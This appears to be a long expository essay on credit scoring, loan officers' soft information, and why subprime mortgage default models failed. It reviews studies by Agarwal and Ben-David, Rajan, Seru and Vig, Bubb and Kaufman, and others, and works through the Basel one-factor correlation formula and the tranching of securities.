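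After the change, the bank asked for collateral (assets it can seize if the borrower defaults) less often. Bellucci and colleagues put the fall at about 15 percent, for a group in which 40 percent of credit lines had collateral. Interest rates changed little overall, partly because headquarters limited the officers' say over them. The fall in collateral was larger for firms close to the branch and for long-standing customers, the borrowers officers would be expected to know best. It was also larger at branches near headquarters. Managers had found it easier to check and reverse officers' recommendations there, so those officers gained more from the change.

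Bellucci and colleagues argue that the officers needed less collateral because they gathered and used more information. But an officer who does favors for friends would also give easier terms to long-standing customers nearby. Default rates would help separate the two explanations, but the study's main results cover only loan terms.

Filomeni and colleagues report that Puri and coauthors studied consumer loans that officers at German savings banks had approved despite automatic scores that pointed to rejection. Officers did this more often for existing customers. These loans performed no differently from comparable loans with scores above the cut-off, which suggests that the officers were picking out borrowers who were more creditworthy than their scores indicated.

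### Paying officers to make more loans

A bank can lose soft information without changing its model or where it makes decisions. Agarwal and Ben-David studied a pilot program at one of the largest American commercial banks. The bank had paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary, but in January 2005 it switched about half of the officers in its New England division to 80 percent of their old salary plus a bonus. The bonus depended on the dollar value of their loans (half the weight), the number of loans (a quarter) and how fast they made decisions (a quarter).

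The bank had two personnel computer systems left over from past mergers, and it applied the new contract to everyone on one of them. The assignment was unrelated to the officers' past performance, though not random, and the two groups' applications and loans were similar the year before. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers over two years.

The officers on the new contract made 31 percent more loans, and the loans were 15 percent larger. The bank had hoped that they would find new customers, but neither the number nor the quality of applications detectably rose. The officers were mostly approving a larger share of applications, and their loans were 24 percent more likely to default.

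The borrowers' recorded credit quality did not decline, and the officers' own risk ratings and the interest rates stayed the same on average. So the extra defaults must come mostly from something the records don't capture. Agarwal and Ben-David attribute them to officers no longer acting on unfavorable soft information. Before the change, an officer might refuse a firm with good accounts because the owner gave evasive answers in the interview. Under the new contract, that refusal cost the officer money, and so did the time spent following up on the doubt.

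The bank tried to protect quality by withholding the bonus from officers if a later review found fault with more than 5 percent of their approvals. But a reviewer who works from the file can hardly penalize an officer for ignoring a doubt that the officer never wrote down. Stein described the same problem, that a bank can't easily reward knowledge it can't verify.

If the loans that officers would have made anyway defaulted as often as before, the additional ones must have defaulted about twice as often. The true ratio is probably lower, because larger loans also contributed to the defaults, and a firm may fail under a larger debt even if the officer has judged it correctly. An earlier draft, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), put the rise in defaults at 28 percent and attributed it to lax approval and aggressive loan terms. Lost soft information probably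 explains a good part of the 24 percent rise, but not all of it.

The change in pay also made it harder for the bank to predict defaults from hard information. Outside credit scores still predicted defaults on loans made by officers on salary, but not on loans made by officers on the new contract. Agarwal and Ben-David's own statistical model of default had a similar problem. It still worked for loans of the usual size but failed for unusually large ones, which were rare in the data used to fit it. Although nobody had changed the scores, they had worked in part because of how the officers chose and sized the loans, so they stopped working when the officers' behavior changed.

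The bank kept all of these loans, so the result can't be due to officers growing careless because securitization would pass the losses to investors. The result also isn't limited to one bank. Cole, Kanz and Klapper had loan officers in India review real applications under different pay schemes, for 14,675 decisions in total. According to Agarwal and Ben-David's summary, officers paid for volume approved more loans, and the quality of the loans fell.

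In a theoretical model by Heider and Inderst (2012), loan officers have to both find customers and report honestly on them. When competition makes finding customers more important, the bank may choose to ignore soft information, approve loans on hard information alone and pay its officers as salespeople. If real banks behave this way, competition causes some of the apparent effect of scoring, because it leads banks to rely on hard information and pay for volume at the same time.

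### When local judgment goes wrong

An officer who is free to use soft information can also misread or abuse it. In *Making Sense of Soft Information*, Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018) looked for misreading at a large American credit union, a bank-like lender owned by its members. Officers there could override guidelines that recommended rejecting applicants with credit scores below 620 or debt payments above 45 percent of income. Staff kept notes on their conversations with customers, and Campbell and colleagues measured soft information by the share of words in these notes that concerned the borrower's life or the writer's impressions, such as "family", "frustrated" or "I think".

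On average, loans with more soft information behind them turned out better, but this pattern reversed in certain conditions. For loans that officers made just before a weekend, an increase of one standard deviation in soft information raised the chance of a write-off by 36 percent, compared with using none. For officers who had once worked in sales, the increase was 30 percent. Soft information also did more harm when both the officer and the borrower were men than in other pairings. Experience at the credit union helped officers cope with distraction, but not with the effects of a sales background or shared gender. None of these conditions affected how well officers used hard information.

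Counting words is a crude way to measure knowledge. An officer may write more about feelings and impressions because the loan is already doubtful. Officers may also get different kinds of borrowers, so Campbell and colleagues checked loans from the call center, which assigned applicants to officers at random. The results generally held in this much smaller sample. The lender was a credit union, and small-business bankers may behave differently.

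Some of these mistakes would average out across a bank. Officers have different backgrounds, so the errors of former salespeople are diluted by everyone else's. But the weekend affects all officers at the same time, so even those who decide independently make somewhat correlated errors.

Favoritism is a different problem, because the officer may know the truth and hide it. Campbell and colleagues cite a study by Hertzberg and coauthors in which officers who expected to hand their borrowers over to a colleague reported more bad news about them, and reported more accurately. They had presumably known some of the bad news earlier. Filomeni and colleagues cite a similar finding by Brown and coauthors that officers at nine Swiss banks adjusted ratings to shield their clients from changes in the hard data. The adjustments had little relation to how the loans later performed, and were more common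 at banks that used the ratings to set interest rates, so the officers seem to have been protecting their clients from higher rates.

A credit score can help with this even when people still make the decision. Paravisini and Schoar studied a Colombian bank that introduced scores at randomly chosen branches while committees kept deciding on the loans. Filomeni and colleagues report that the committees became more likely to reach a decision, and that much of the improvement came from just knowing that a score would become available. The bank's profits rose, which Campbell and colleagues take as a sign that officers had not always been using soft information in the bank's interest.

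## Why default models failed on American subprime mortgages

In the early 2000s, American lenders securitized most of their subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with a recent history of credit trouble. This meant pooling the loans and selling investors claims on the repayments. Investors and rating agencies used statistical models to predict how many loans in a pool would default, and for loans made in 2005 and 2006 the predictions were far too low. In the eight months from July 2007, an index based on the cost of insuring top-rated subprime securities fell by about 45 percent.

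Most of these models were separate from the ones that approved the loans. They had to predict the level of defaults in a whole pool, while the approval models only had to rank applicants. Both kinds used hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house (the loan-to-value ratio).

### How selling loans can spoil a model

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that the models failed partly because securitization changed what lenders tried to find out. It extends Stein's account of loan officers and headquarters to lenders and investors.

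In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, a lender sees an applicant's hard information for free and can pay to gather soft information. Paying isn't worthwhile if the hard information is very good or very bad, but for applicants in between, it is worthwhile to a lender that will keep the loan. Investors who buy loans see only the hard information and the interest rate, so they pay the same price for loans that match on both. A lender that investigates and refuses a bad borrower therefore loses a sale and gets nothing in return.

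Investors in this model work out that the lender has stopped investigating, and they pay less for every loan in the group. But the lower price doesn't lead the lender to start investigating again, because investors can't tell a careful lender from a careless one and would pay both the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people with a credit score of 600 apply for a mortgage. Eighty have secure jobs, and 5 percent of them would default. The other 20 are likely to lose their jobs soon, and 40 percent of them would default. The two groups look identical on paper, but the lender can tell them apart by spending $200 per applicant on phone calls. On a loan it keeps, the lender earns $5,000 if the borrower repays and loses $30,000 if the borrower defaults. On a loan it sells, it earns a $2,000 fee whether or not the borrower defaults.

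A lender that keeps its loans would lose an average of $9,000 on each of the 20 insecure borrowers, or $180,000 in total, so it is worth spending $20,000 on calls to avoid them. If the lender sold every loan instead, the calls would still cost $20,000, and turning those borrowers away would lose it another $40,000 in fees. With these numbers, the calls stop being worthwhile once the lender expects to sell more than about 73 percent of its loans.

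Now suppose a statistician fits a default model to loans made while the lender still made the calls. Every borrower with a score of 600 in those records had a secure job, so the model predicts that 5 percent of borrowers with that score will default. After the lender stops calling, all 100 applicants get loans and 12 percent default. At a score of 750, perhaps only one applicant in 100 has an insecure job and the rest default 1 percent of the time, so the same change would raise defaults only from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent. The model's errors are therefore largest for borrowers with low scores.

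This is an example of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. A statistical relationship in past data depends on how people behaved at the time. If their incentives change, their behavior may change too, and the relationship can stop holding. In the example, 5 percent was the correct default rate for borrowers whom the lender had called. That rate no longer applied, and more records from the same period would only have made the statistician more confident in it.

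### Tests on loans from 1997 to 2006

Rajan and colleagues tested the argument on about 2.9 million securitized subprime loans for home purchases. Lenders securitized about 30 percent of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006. The figures below come from the January 2009 draft. The published article, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), covers the same years and reaches the same main conclusions.

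If lenders stopped using soft information, hard information should explain more of the interest rates they charged. In 1997, the credit score and loan-to-value ratio together explained only 3 percent of the variation in rates. This share rose to 14 percent in 2000, 32 percent in 2003 and 50 percent in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones.

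The published article reports that interest rates became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased. Together with lenders' greater reliance on credit scores, this is consistent with lenders having stopped using their other knowledge to set rates. Lenders might have relied more on scores because they had bought software that set rates by score, or because scores had improved, but better scores should have made interest rates a better predictor of default.

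Next, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000. The model used the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and the type of loan to predict whether the borrower would default within 24 months. It had separate weights for low-documentation loans, for which borrowers did not have to prove their income. They then used the model to predict defaults on later loans.

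The first three columns of figures below show how the model performed. The last two come from an easier test, in which Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year to all earlier loans. Errors are actual minus predicted defaults, in percentage points.

| Year of loan | Actual defaults | Predicted by 1997–2000 model | Error | Refitted model's error, low documentation | Refitted model's error, full documentation |
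|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 14.7 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 25.5 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

The errors were largest where soft information should matter most. For loans made in 2006, the original model's error was about 8 points larger when the borrower's credit score was 70 points lower, and about 2 points larger when the loan-to-value ratio was 10 points higher. Besides predicting too few defaults overall, the model also got worse at telling good loans from bad ones.

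One odd result from the early loans suggests that lenders' screening had shaped the model. Among low-documentation loans, a higher loan-to-value ratio went with slightly fewer defaults, after controlling for the other variables. Rajan and colleagues suggest that lenders had looked especially hard at people who wanted to borrow a lot without proving their income. If so, the model treated a high ratio as harmless because lenders had screened these borrowers so carefully. Another possible explanation they give is that the interest rate already captured much of the risk.

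As a placebo test, Rajan and colleagues used models fitted to earlier years to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000. Lenders were still keeping most of their loans then, so the models should have worked, and they did. Of these loans, 11 to 12 percent defaulted, and the average prediction errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, neither distinguishable from zero.

The errors for the next few years are harder to interpret than those for 2005 and 2006. The refitted model did about equally badly on low- and full-documentation loans from 2001 and 2002, whereas a loss of soft information should have caused larger errors on low-documentation loans. The recession that lasted for much of 2001 in the United States may be a simpler explanation.

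The original model also had a flaw that probably exaggerated its early errors. It treated a high interest rate as a sign of a risky borrower, which made sense when comparing loans from the same year. But mortgage rates across the United States fell by about 2 percentage points between 2000 and 2003. A drop of that size cut the model's predicted odds of default by about 37 percent, for example from a 12 percent chance to about 8 percent, even if the borrower was no safer. That 4-point difference is nearly as large as the model's whole error for 2001 to 2003. Lower payments do prevent some defaults, so part of the reduction was justified. The flaw can't explain most of the error for 2006, or why the refitted model later did so much worse on low-documentation loans.

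That difference between the two kinds of loan seems like the best evidence in the study. It grew from 1.0 point for loans made in 2003 to 10.3 points for those made in 2006. Lenders made both kinds in much the same places. About 82 percent of the zip codes with the most loans of one kind were also among those with the most loans of the other. So a local fall in house prices or rise in unemployment would have hit both groups.

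### House prices, false reports and optimism

Falling house prices clearly caused many of the defaults on loans from 2005 and 2006. Borrowers who lose their jobs can usually sell the house and repay the mortgage if the house has gained value, but not if it is worth less than they owe.

To account for changes in house prices, Rajan and colleagues gave the refitted model the actual change in each state's prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. Its average error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans. Compared with the original model's errors of 14.7 and 25.5 points, only about a third of the error remained for 2005 loans and about a quarter for 2006 loans. Rajan and colleagues report that about half remained because they compare with the refitted model's errors before house prices were added.

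House prices might also explain part of the remaining error. A state average hides neighborhoods where prices fell much further. House prices had mostly been rising in the years used to fit the model, so its data held few examples of what happens when prices fall.

House prices don't explain the model's errors on loans made from 2001 to 2004. Nationally, prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, and adding them to the model made little difference to those errors. Some borrowers defaulted even though their houses were gaining value. Rajan and colleagues point out that more than 70 percent of the loans had penalties for early repayment, which made selling expensive, and that some owners had probably borrowed more against the house.

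False information in loan files is another possible cause. The default model did not use income, so overstating it could not have misled the model directly, but it could have helped a borrower get a loan that an honest application would not. False claims about occupancy could have distorted the results more directly, because the study covers only homes that borrowers were supposed to live in, and speculators who lied about this would have been counted as ordinary homeowners. An inflated appraisal would have made the recorded loan-to-value ratio too low.

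Rajan and colleagues tested whether the model's errors arose because borrowers had temporarily raised their credit scores. Scores raised this way should have dropped soon after the borrowers got their loans. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model's errors were larger for those with low scores, so this explanation does not fit.

More generally, they argue that a careful lender could have discovered most false reports, so failing to catch them is a loss of soft information. This is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, since almost anything that got worse without appearing in the data would support it. The distinction between false reports and other lost soft information also matters for what lenders should do, because demanding pay slips would catch a false income but would not replace a loan officer's judgment about whether the job will last.

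A third rival explanation is that lenders knowingly accepted riskier borrowers, as banks that scored small-business loans seem to have done, because investors' demand for mortgages had made it cheaper to raise money. But interest rates for borrowers with the same credit score became more alike, when they should have spread out if lenders knew which borrowers were riskier and charged them more.

Shared optimism about house prices is harder to rule out. If lenders and investors believed that prices would keep rising, they would have seen little point in asking about a borrower's job, because a borrower in trouble could always sell the house. Lenders would then have checked less and charged similar borrowers similar rates even if they had planned to keep every loan. Rajan and colleagues cite Gerardi and coauthors, who found that foreclosures responded predictably to house prices, but that market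 participants thought a fall in prices unlikely.

Some evidence also suggests that rating agencies did not anticipate the change. Investors holding the riskier claims on a mortgage pool took the first losses, which gave the top-rated securities a cushion. If the agencies had foreseen which pools would do worse than the old models predicted, they should have required larger cushions for those pools. But Rajan and colleagues found little relation between the size of the cushion and the model's error among pools with many low-documentation loans. Real investors, who relied on these ratings, may therefore have been less well informed than investors in the theoretical model.

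Optimism and the incentive to sell could both have contributed, and this study can't separate their effects. It had no data on how much each lender securitized, so it compares years, and many other things changed between 1997 and 2006. It also covers only loans that lenders sold. A better test would compare loans that differed only in how easily the lender could sell them.

### The dispute over a score of 620

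In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2007) thought they had found a way to test whether securitization affected how carefully lenders screened borrowers. People with credit scores of 619 and 620 are almost equally risky, but they argued that investors followed a rule of thumb that made them much more willing to buy loans to people with scores of at least 620. Lenders therefore had less reason to be careful at 620 than at 619. They found that borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below it, despite their slightly better scores, and concluded that easier securitization had made lenders careless.

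Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard* instead attributes the jump to Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guidelines from the 1990s, which included advice to review applicants more closely if they scored below 620. Underwriting software spread this advice through the industry. A closer review costs roughly the same for each applicant, so it makes sense to reserve it for those risky enough to justify it. Lenders that follow such a rule will turn away more bad risks at 619 than at 620, so they will make fewer loans just below the cut-off and have fewer defaults on them, whether or not they sell the loans.

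The two explanations differ on whether lenders sold a larger share of loans with credit scores just above 620 than just below it. Keys and colleagues' main data contained only securitized loans, so it could not be used to compare these shares. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, and again at 660, but the share securitized did not jump at either score.

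Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had combined two separate markets. They argued that only private securitizers used the rule of thumb, so adding loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hid the jump in the share of loans sold. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped. In their main sample for 2003 to 2007, at least 18 percent of loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times.

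Loans for which mixing could not be the problem also had jumps at the cut-offs. A companion paper, *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, found them among loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and among loans made in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed. "Jumbo" loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, had a jump in defaults without a jump in the share securitized.

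Keys and colleagues also drew on laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey. They treated the laws as only making loans harder to securitize, and took the resulting change in defaults around a credit score of 620 as support for their theory. Bubb and Kaufman objected that the laws were meant to prevent defaults directly, for example by requiring lenders, for some loans, to believe that the borrower could repay. They also found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans securitized.

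Bubb and Kaufman's argument seems stronger, so the cut-off at 620 is not good evidence that securitization made lenders careless, although it doesn't show that securitization was harmless either. Rajan and colleagues' main tests don't depend on the cut-off, but their 2009 draft cites Keys and colleagues as further evidence against the cheaper-funding explanation, and that evidence is now weak.

If Bubb and Kaufman are right, borrowers with a credit score of 620 defaulted more often than those with 619 because lenders relied on the score instead of screening them more closely. This also suggests that closer screening was useful, since it kept out some applicants who would have defaulted.

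### Separating scoring from securitization

Scoring and securitization grew together in the subprime market, so their effects are easy to confuse. The placebo test suggests that hard-information models could work reasonably well there while lenders still kept most of their loans, but this evidence is weak because the test covers two years with no serious downturn.

Models can also fail without securitization. Outside credit scores failed at the bank that paid some of its New England loan officers by volume, even though it kept all the loans. In both cases, a change in incentives discouraged acting on soft information.

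Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, show that the problem persisted after private securitization collapsed. They used data on millions of American mortgages made from 2004 to 2016, including loans that lenders kept. They fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults for each of the other years.

A model fitted to 2006 loans predicted 37 percent too few defaults among home-purchase loans made a year later. When Kiefer and Mayock added the actual later path of house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates, the shortfall fell to 12 percent. For refinance loans, it fell from 52 percent to 32 percent. Economic conditions therefore explained much of the failure, but not all of it.

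Models fitted to bad years predicted too many defaults instead of too few. The one fitted to 2007 purchase loans predicted more than four times as many defaults as occurred among 2015 loans. Even a model fitted to 2009 loans and given the later economic conditions predicted 42 percent too many. By then private securitization had almost disappeared, so it can't be the general reason that default models fail.

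The weight a model should give each fact changed greatly over time. Among purchase loans made in 2007, borrowers with no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60 percent of the house's value. Among 2016 loans, the difference was 0.9 points. Kiefer and Mayock attribute changes like this to shifts in how the recorded facts relate to later shocks, such as a lost job or a fall in the house's value. Stricter lending after the crisis could also have contributed, because borrowers with no down payment may have had to be safer in other ways.

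Kiefer and Mayock also tried a random forest, a more flexible machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees and can detect complicated interactions between variables. It usually predicted the number of defaults less accurately than the simpler logistic regression. Having few variables in the data may have put the random forest at a disadvantage, but no method can learn a relationship that appears only after the training data end.

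The two studies disagree somewhat about whether training on longer loan histories helps. Rajan and colleagues warn that adding older data can make predictions worse, because it mixes loans made under different incentives. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the logistic model more stable, though it did little for the random forest. Both could be right, because a longer history can include past recessions but not the effects of an incentive that lenders have never faced.

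This evidence does not rule out securitization as a cause of the subprime errors. But Kiefer and Mayock's results show that a model can make large errors for other reasons, so the total error is a poor measure of how much soft information was lost. The growing gap between low- and full-documentation loans is more specific evidence for Rajan and colleagues' theory. Lost soft information probably contributed, but less than the total error suggests, and falling house prices probably mattered more for loans made in 2006.

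Scoring may still have helped cause the damage by making loans easier to sell. Bhidé (2017) argues that limiting the information lenders use, including soft information, makes large-scale securitization easier, and compares this with the rules against insider trading. Share buyers worry less about being cheated if sellers aren't allowed to trade on secrets, and mortgage buyers may worry less if the lender has looked only at facts that it also reports to them.

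Lenders could securitize mortgages on a large scale without credit scores. Bubb and Kaufman note that lenders securitized about 65 percent of new American mortgages by value in 1993, before they widely used bureau scores, and 68 percent in 2006. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the largest buyers, set detailed underwriting rules, checked whether lenders followed them, and guaranteed payments to investors. Buyers of private subprime securities had no such guarantee, so they depended much more on the accuracy of default models.

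## Whether defaults became more correlated

The subprime models predicted too few defaults on average. A lender also needs to know whether defaults will happen at the same time, and credit scores contain little information about that. *A Portfolio View of Consumer Credit* (Musto and Souleles, 2005) describes a pool of loans with an expected default rate of 5 percent. If the borrowers default independently of each other, about 5 percent of them default every year. But the average is also 5 percent if nobody defaults in 19 years out of 20 and everybody defaults in the other one. The second case could ruin a bank, even though the borrowers could have the same scores in both.

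Credit scoring could have made defaults more correlated, because an error in one model can affect loans to similar borrowers everywhere at once. It could also have protected lenders by helping them spread their loans across more places.

### The formula in bank capital rules

International bank capital rules use a model in which a single shared factor, roughly the state of the economy, makes borrowers default together. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), by the Basel Committee of bank regulators, traces this one-factor model to Merton's 1974 model, in which borrowers default when their assets are worth less than they owe.

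The model gives each borrower a number for financial strength in a given year:

√r · Z + √(1 − r) · e

Z is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and e is the borrower's own luck. Each is an independent draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between any two borrowers' strengths is r, which ranges from 0, where only luck matters, to 1, where only the economy matters.

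Let N(x) be the share of the bell curve that lies below x, and N⁻¹ its inverse, so that N(−2.05) is about 0.02 and N⁻¹(0.02) is about −2.05. A borrower whose average probability of default is p defaults when their strength falls below N⁻¹(p). A bad year at percentile q is worse than a share q of all years, so Z equals −N⁻¹(q). In a pool of many small loans, individual luck averages out, and the default rate in that year is

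N( (N⁻¹(p) + √r · N⁻¹(q)) / √(1 − r) )

With p = 2 percent and q = 99 percent, the default rate is about 5.8 percent if r is 0.05 and 10.6 percent if r is 0.15. A q of 99 percent represents a year so bad that it comes once a century on average. The Basel rules use a once-in-1,000-years standard, q = 99.9 percent, which raises the rates to 8.1 and 17.6 percent.

Economists call r the asset correlation. It is much larger than the correlation between defaults, which is about 0.024 when r is 0.15 and p is 2 percent.

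The Basel Committee set r at 0.15 for home mortgages and 0.04 for credit cards. The mortgage figure was based on more detailed models, which simulated house prices and interest rates, rather than directly on default records. Calem and Follain (2003) explain in *The Asset-Correlation Parameter in Basel II for Mortgages on Single-Family Residences* that Federal Reserve staff calculated how much capital each model implied, then looked for the r that would make the simple formula give similar answers. The matching value varied, but 0.15 was within the range. The Basel Committee adds that it set a high r for mortgages partly because they last so long, so the figure also covers risks other than bunching.

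### A shared shock or a shared mistake

Many loans can go bad together because a recession or a fall in house prices hits all the borrowers, or because the lender's model was too optimistic about a whole class of borrowers. In the formula, r measures exposure to the shared shock, and the model's over-optimism is an error in p.

Suppose a model estimates a 2 percent chance of default for borrowers whose true chance is 4 percent, and r is 0.05. The table compares this case with a correct model at two values of r. A typical year means the median year.

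| | Defaults in a typical year | Defaults in a once-a-century year |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct (2%), r = 0.05 | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Model correct (2%), r = 0.15 | 1.3% | 10.6% |
| Model wrong (true rate 4%), r = 0.05 | 3.6% | 10.3% |

In the bad year, the mistake does almost as much damage as tripling r. A bank looking only at that year could easily conclude that its borrowers were more closely linked than it had thought, when in fact it had misjudged how risky they were.

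This mistake would show up in typical years, because defaults would run at twice the predicted rate. But if a model is wrong only about what happens when house prices fall, lenders may not notice the error until prices fall. Some of the errors in the subprime models were of this kind.

A lender's uncertainty about p can itself make defaults correlated. Suppose the true default rate for any class of borrowers is equally likely to be 1 or 3 percent, and borrowers otherwise default independently. If 100 loan officers each judge a different class and err independently, about half of the classes turn out at each rate, and the bank's overall default rate stays close to 2 percent. If one model makes the same error for every class, the overall rate is either 1 or 3 percent. This shared error produces a default correlation of about 0.005, not far below the 0.007 that comes from an r of 0.05 when p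 is 2 percent.

The Basel Committee chose its 99.9 percent standard partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. That margin would have been enough in the table's example, since a bank prepared for a default rate of 17.6 percent could cope with 10.3 percent.

### Which mortgages default together

Varotto and Ventura (2023), in *Correlation and Residential Mortgage Defaults*, estimated r from 25 million American mortgages made between 1999 and 2017 and bought by Freddie Mac. They fitted a model of each loan's yearly chance of default, once for normal conditions and once for the crisis years of 2009 to 2011. They then used the crisis figure as the bad-year chance of default in the one-factor formula and solved for r.

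| Credit score | Defaults in 2006 | Defaults in 2010 | Increase | Average estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 580 | 3.01% | 8.38% | 2.8 times | 0.016 |
| 580 to 669 | 1.61% | 7.04% | 4.4 times | 0.019 |
| 670 to 739 | 0.52% | 3.24% | 6.2 times | 0.021 |
| 740 to 799 | 0.16% | 0.98% | 6.1 times | 0.021 |
| 800 and above | 0.09% | 0.34% | 3.8 times | 0.020 |

The estimates hardly vary with credit score and have no steady relationship with the loan-to-value ratio. The average was 0.023 both for borrowers who owed more than the house was worth and for those who owed 60 to 70 percent of its value. The estimates vary much more with loan size and region. Averages ranged from 0.007 for loans of up to $100,000 to 0.053 for those above $450,000, and the average was 0.031 in the Far West and 0.015 around the Great Lakes. These two patterns probably overlap, because houses on the West Coast are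 expensive.

Varotto and Ventura never found an r above about 0.13, and they conclude the regulators' 0.15 is cautious. But their method treats the crisis as a once-in-1,000-years event, though their introduction lists three major American crises in the last century in which mortgages played a part. Assuming such crises are more frequent raises the estimates. Across all their loans, defaults rose from about 0.6 percent a year to about 2.2 percent in the crisis. That implies an r of 0.03 if such a crisis comes once in 1,000 years, 0.06 if it comes once in 100 years, and 0.08 if it comes once in 50. The regulators' figure still looks cautious for the average mortgage, but perhaps not for very large loans.

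The ranking of causes is also unsettled. The July 2023 version emphasizes loan size and the borrower's debt payments relative to income. Ventura and Varotto's *Correlation and Residential Mortgage Defaults*, an earlier draft from January 2023, used the same number of loans from the same years but named location, credit score and loan-to-value ratio as the main influences.

Older research found a clearer link with borrower quality. *Contagion in Subprime Mortgage Defaults* (Heinen, Kau and colleagues, 2014) reports that Cowan and Cowan found defaults at one subprime lender were more correlated among loans with worse internal ratings. This may be consistent with the flat estimates in the table, because Cowan and Cowan measured the correlation between defaults themselves, which is higher for riskier borrowers even if r is the same for everyone. With r at 0.05, for example, the correlation between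 defaults is 0.007 for borrowers with a 2 percent chance of default and 0.018 for those with a 10 percent chance.

Musto and Souleles got a similar result for consumer credit in general. They followed about 100,000 people's credit scores every month from March 1997 to March 2000, converted the scores to default probabilities, and measured how each person's probability moved with the average. The covariance was higher for people with low scores and for people who were young, single, renting or on low incomes. But covariance also depends on how far a probability moves, and risky borrowers' probabilities have more room to move. The economy was growing in these years, so the results might not hold in a recession.

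### Borrowers with high scores

Default rates rose by a larger multiple among borrowers with scores of 670 to 799 than among those with the lowest scores. *Credit Scores* (2024) cites a study by Albanesi and coauthors that found that mortgage delinquencies rose markedly among high-score borrowers in the 2007–2009 housing crisis. It takes the increase as a sign that scoring models at the time did not accurately reflect these borrowers' risk.

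A large proportional rise is weak evidence of this on its own, because a shared shock should also raise low default rates proportionally more than high ones. With r at 0.03, a once-in-1,000-years shock would raise a default rate of 0.16 percent to 0.7 percent, more than four times as high, but would only about triple a rate of 3 percent. The scores still separated safer borrowers from riskier ones even in 2010, when those who scored 740 to 799 defaulted about one-seventh as often as those who scored 580 to 669. But a given score meant a much higher chance of default than before.

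Better evidence comes from how well the scores ranked people. *Credit Scores* used the credit records of a million American households to calculate how often a widely used score ranked a borrower who would default below one who would not. It did so about 85 percent of the time on average, but notably less often during the crisis. A machine-learning model using the same kind of information averaged about 91 percent and stayed stable. Its builders refitted it every quarter, which may have helped.

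High scores may have become less reliable partly because lenders used them to justify other risks. *Credit scoring and loan default* reports that in the mortgage boom of 2000 to 2006, subprime lenders increasingly let a good score make up for riskier features of a loan, and that loans performed worse as a result. A borrower with a score of 700 might then have been more likely than before to have a very small down payment, for example. If many lenders do this, they misjudge the same class of borrowers at the same time.

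### How securities magnified the errors

Default correlation mattered especially to investors in securities that divided a pool's repayments into ranked claims, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after losses have used up the others. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, give an example with two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. The senior tranche loses money only if both bonds default, which happens 1 percent of the time if their defaults are unrelated, but 10 percent of the time if they always default together.

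Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default over five years, and investors recovered half their money if it defaulted. The middle tranche of each pool covered losses between 6 and 12 percent of the pool. It had a 2 percent chance of losing money, which put its rating in the BBB range, the lowest investment-grade range.

Next, they put the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it the same way. The simulation treated the 40 original pools as unrelated, so few of their tranches would fail together, and the middle tranche of the new pool got the top rating, AAA. Banks did much the same with real mortgage securities.

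The table below gives the ratings the tranches would deserve if the assumptions were wrong.

| Assumption changed | Original middle tranche | Repackaged middle tranche |
|---|---|---|
| None | BBB range | AAA |
| Correlation 0.40 instead of 0.20 | BB range | B range |
| Correlation 0.60 instead of 0.20 | B range | C |
| Default probability 7.5% instead of 5% | B range | BBB range |
| Default probability 10% instead of 5% | CCC | Too low to rate |

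The correlations in the table seem to be on a different scale from r. The results fit the one-factor formula if 0.20 is √r, which makes r 0.04. (If r were 0.20, the original middle tranche would lose money about 9 percent of the time instead of 2 percent.) On this reading, the change from 0.20 to 0.40 raises r from 0.04 to 0.16. Varotto and Ventura's estimates differ from the regulators' 0.15 by about the same amount, so a disagreement as large as the one among specialists could turn a top-rated security into junk.

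Errors in the default probability were at least as damaging. Doubling it to 10 percent halved the repackaged tranche's expected payoff, but reduced that of the original pools' senior tranches by only 0.01 percent. Coval and colleagues changed the probability in all 40 pools at once, as would happen if one flawed model had rated them all. If each pool's model had erred independently, some pools would have had lower losses than expected, which would have offset part of the damage.

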